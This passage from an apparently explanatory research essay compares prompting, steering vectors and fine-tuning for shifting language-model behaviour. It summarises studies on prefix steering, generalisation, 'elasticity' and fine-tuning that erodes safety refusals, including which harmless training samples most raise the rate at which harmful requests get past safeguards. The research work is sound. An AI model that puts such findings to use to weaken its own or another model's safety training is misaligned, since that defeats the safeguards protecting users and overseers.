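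The match may fail for other tokens, because each has a different query and can weight the earlier tokens differently. If a later token gives the existing token and the prompt token a weight of 2 each, their average value should be 4, but the steered token's value is still 5. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the cases where the match is exact. Adding prompt tokens or steered tokens generally leaves fewer such cases. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the errors followed this pattern. The proof covers one layer with everything else held fixed, and Zhu and Zhu say it doesn't establish that steered and prompted models behave the same.

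The analysis suggested that, since a prompt acts only through the text at the start, a steering vector might also work if applied only briefly. *Prefix Steering* applies the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. Zhu and Zhu tested this on four models and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the answer to a mathematics problem. The brief intervention often kept most of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's other abilities. It even influenced the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

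Prompting was better than Prefix Steering for some tasks and worse for others. It worked well when the model had to put its final answer in a box, which models tend to do anyway, and less well when the model had to leave the box out. Zhu and Zhu suggest that steering may be better at overriding a habit. If so, a low prior in the belief model would be a bigger obstacle for prompting than for steering, and the two techniques would differ most on the odd rules that "arbitrary" is meant to cover.

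### Where does fine-tuning fit?

Fine-tuning and steering are easy to write in the same form. A layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds a fixed list of numbers, the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that a steering vector amounts to a change in the bias, whereas fine-tuning can also change W. The resulting changes in the layer's output are

steering: mΔb

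fine-tuning: m(ΔW h + Δb)

where m scales the intervention. The fine-tuning change depends on h, and so on the facts of the case. It could add to the score of a small apartment and subtract from that of a large one within a single layer, whereas steering has to leave that work to later layers.

Xu and colleagues trained steering vectors, LoRA adapters and changes to one layer's parameters, then varied m, the strength at which they applied each one. They measured preference as the log odds of an answer that fits the target against one that doesn't. For all three interventions, the log odds rose roughly linearly at small m, then flattened. The chance of a coherent answer to the request peaked near m = 0 and fell on either side. This result comes closest to giving the belief model a term for fine-tuning, but m measures only how strongly a finished training run is applied. A comparison with shots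 would require the number of examples the run needed. Xu and colleagues also didn't test prompting.

A training step changes a model's parameters slightly, which changes its activations for every later prompt. *COLD-STEER* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) estimates that change in activations from a set of examples and adds it directly, without changing the parameters. One version of the method calculates a different change for each prompt. Another version, which needs less computation, adds the same change every time. Sharma and Trivedi show that the ordinary average-difference vector is a special case of this second version for a particular training objective. They report steering success of up to 95% with a fiftieth of the examples that the best competing method needed.

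So an ordinary steering vector can be read as a crude version of one step of fine-tuning. Real fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps, each starting from the model the last one produced, so the resemblance may not last. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a more general equivalence between changes to parameters and trained changes to activations, and cites work that treats in-context learning as an implicit change to the parameters. These results show that one technique can produce the kind of change another makes, but not that a model given the same 50 apartment choices as prompt examples, as fine-tuning data or as contrasts for a steering vector would end up following the same rule in each case.

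### The same examples, learned two ways

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared prompting with fine-tuning by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or as training data. In one experiment the facts described fictional celebrities. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others the examples included both orders. When asked to name a celebrity in the first group from the description, the model answered almost perfectly with the facts in its prompt. After fine-tuning it got nearly every such question wrong, because it always preferred names from the second group, which it had seen after a description in training.

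In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning on simple logical deductions from made-up statements. Its lead was smaller on a large set of connected facts about invented animals and objects, and almost disappeared when the model had seen only one fact about a category. But when Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and added those inferences to the training data, fine-tuning matched in-context learning and sometimes did better.

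Most of these tests concern facts, but *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests rules, using artificial languages with a known grammar. Fine-tuning was better at judging new strings like those in the examples, and the two techniques did equally well on strings of a different kind. They generalised in similar ways at first, but less similarly as both improved with more examples. In-context learning was also more sensitive to which symbols the language used, even when the grammar was the same.

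An apartment rule is more like a grammar than a set of facts about celebrities, so fine-tuning would probably do better on new pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs. But the Gemini result suggests that the learning may not carry over to a new format. For example, a model trained only on pairs listed as A and B might not apply the rule when a user describes one apartment and asks whether to take it. An exchange rate measured with 10 examples may also be wrong for 1,000 if the two techniques diverge as examples are added.

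### Trained behaviour can spring back

Fine-tuning also differs from the other techniques in that later training can undo it, whereas a prompt or a vector has the same effect each time it is applied to the same model. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency *elasticity*. The paper treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, and proves in an idealised setting that further training harms the fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned behaviour fades about 1,000 times faster than the pre-trained behaviour.

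In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen the most positive reviews turned negative fastest. The shift then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models being close to their pre-training behaviour again. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

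They also found that, in all 27 comparisons, models had a lower training loss when learning to imitate their earlier versions than their later ones. They take this as evidence that returning a model to an earlier version is easier than moving it to a later one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the loss also depends on how predictable each version's text is, and one of the differences was only 0.0002.

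*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) later found that the effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on which training examples are used. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in three different ways. The share of harmful requests that got past the model's safeguards rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the examples that called for the largest changes to the parameters, to 12.7% with random examples, and to 5.8% with examples that called for changes near the median size. The examples that called for the largest changes also left the model closest to its pre-training behaviour. Many of them had short answers, which were very different from the long replies the model usually gives. Training on apartment choices with one-letter answers could have the same effect.

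*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) shows that models that had learned harmful behaviour lost it after a few steps of training on harmless data, just as safe models lost their safety after training on harmful data. Behaviour learned from narrow data, such as refusals that all followed one template, disappeared faster than behaviour learned from varied data. This suggests that a rule for choosing apartments may last longer if the model is trained on choices in many formats.

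Two models with the same baseline can also differ in how easily they move toward a behaviour if one has been trained toward it before. Huang and colleagues trained models toward a behaviour, trained them back until they scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the first round of training. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models learned when it was repeated. A simple pull toward pre-training doesn't explain this.

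Because of elasticity, an alignability score taken right after fine-tuning may be far too high for a model that gets regular updates, though it may be accurate for one that nobody will train again. The evaluator could train the model on a fixed number of unrelated examples and test it again. The evaluator should also retest prompts and steering vectors after this training, since a vector built for the old parameters may not suit the new ones.

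### What would a shared mechanism mean for a single measure?

Even if the belief model is right and every technique only adds to the same log odds, one number for each model and target would be enough only if the techniques' effects rose and fell together from target to target. The two rules below are invented, with α = 0.5.

| | Prior b | Effect of steering a | Effect of shots γ | Strength needed without shots | Shots needed without steering |
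|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | −8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Rule 2 | −6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Rule 1 is easier to reach by steering and rule 2 is easier to reach with examples in the prompt, although both techniques change the same quantity. Prompting and steering could therefore share a mechanism even though the order of targets by difficulty was found to differ between them.

The main question is whether a and γ are correlated across targets. If targets that respond well to examples always responded well to steering, an evaluator could fit the formula once on an open model and then predict steering from shots alone. That would be useful for closed models, where outsiders can supply examples but can't access the activations. The persona data contain a hint of this. Narcissism responded less to steering than the other four personas and also needed more shots, and Bigelow and colleagues suggest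 that a weak signal for the concept explains both. But that is only one persona out of five, and SteerEval, which covered a wider range of targets, found almost no agreement between prompting and steering. Its prompts described the target, though, so it didn't test γ.

On this evidence, the mechanism seems more likely to be only partly shared. If so, the techniques share a starting point, but each has its own rate of progress. The starting point is the prior b, which measures how far the model's answers are from the target before any intervention. The rates a and γ have to be measured separately, along with the range of strengths over which steering works. Fine-tuning would need its own rate and another number for how quickly the effect fades.

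Additivity also matters for alignability, because the best intervention within the budget may be a combination of techniques. In the first invented example, steering at a strength of 3 gives the target answer a 12% chance and a single shot gives it 0.25%, but the two together give it 50%. Testing each technique alone would therefore underestimate how far the model can be moved. *Steer Like the LLM* reports gains from combining techniques in real models. Adding S-PSR to the prompt raised the share of formatting instructions that Gemma-2-9B followed from 86% to 93%, and raised Phi-3-mini's from 73% to 90%, with a small loss of coherence.
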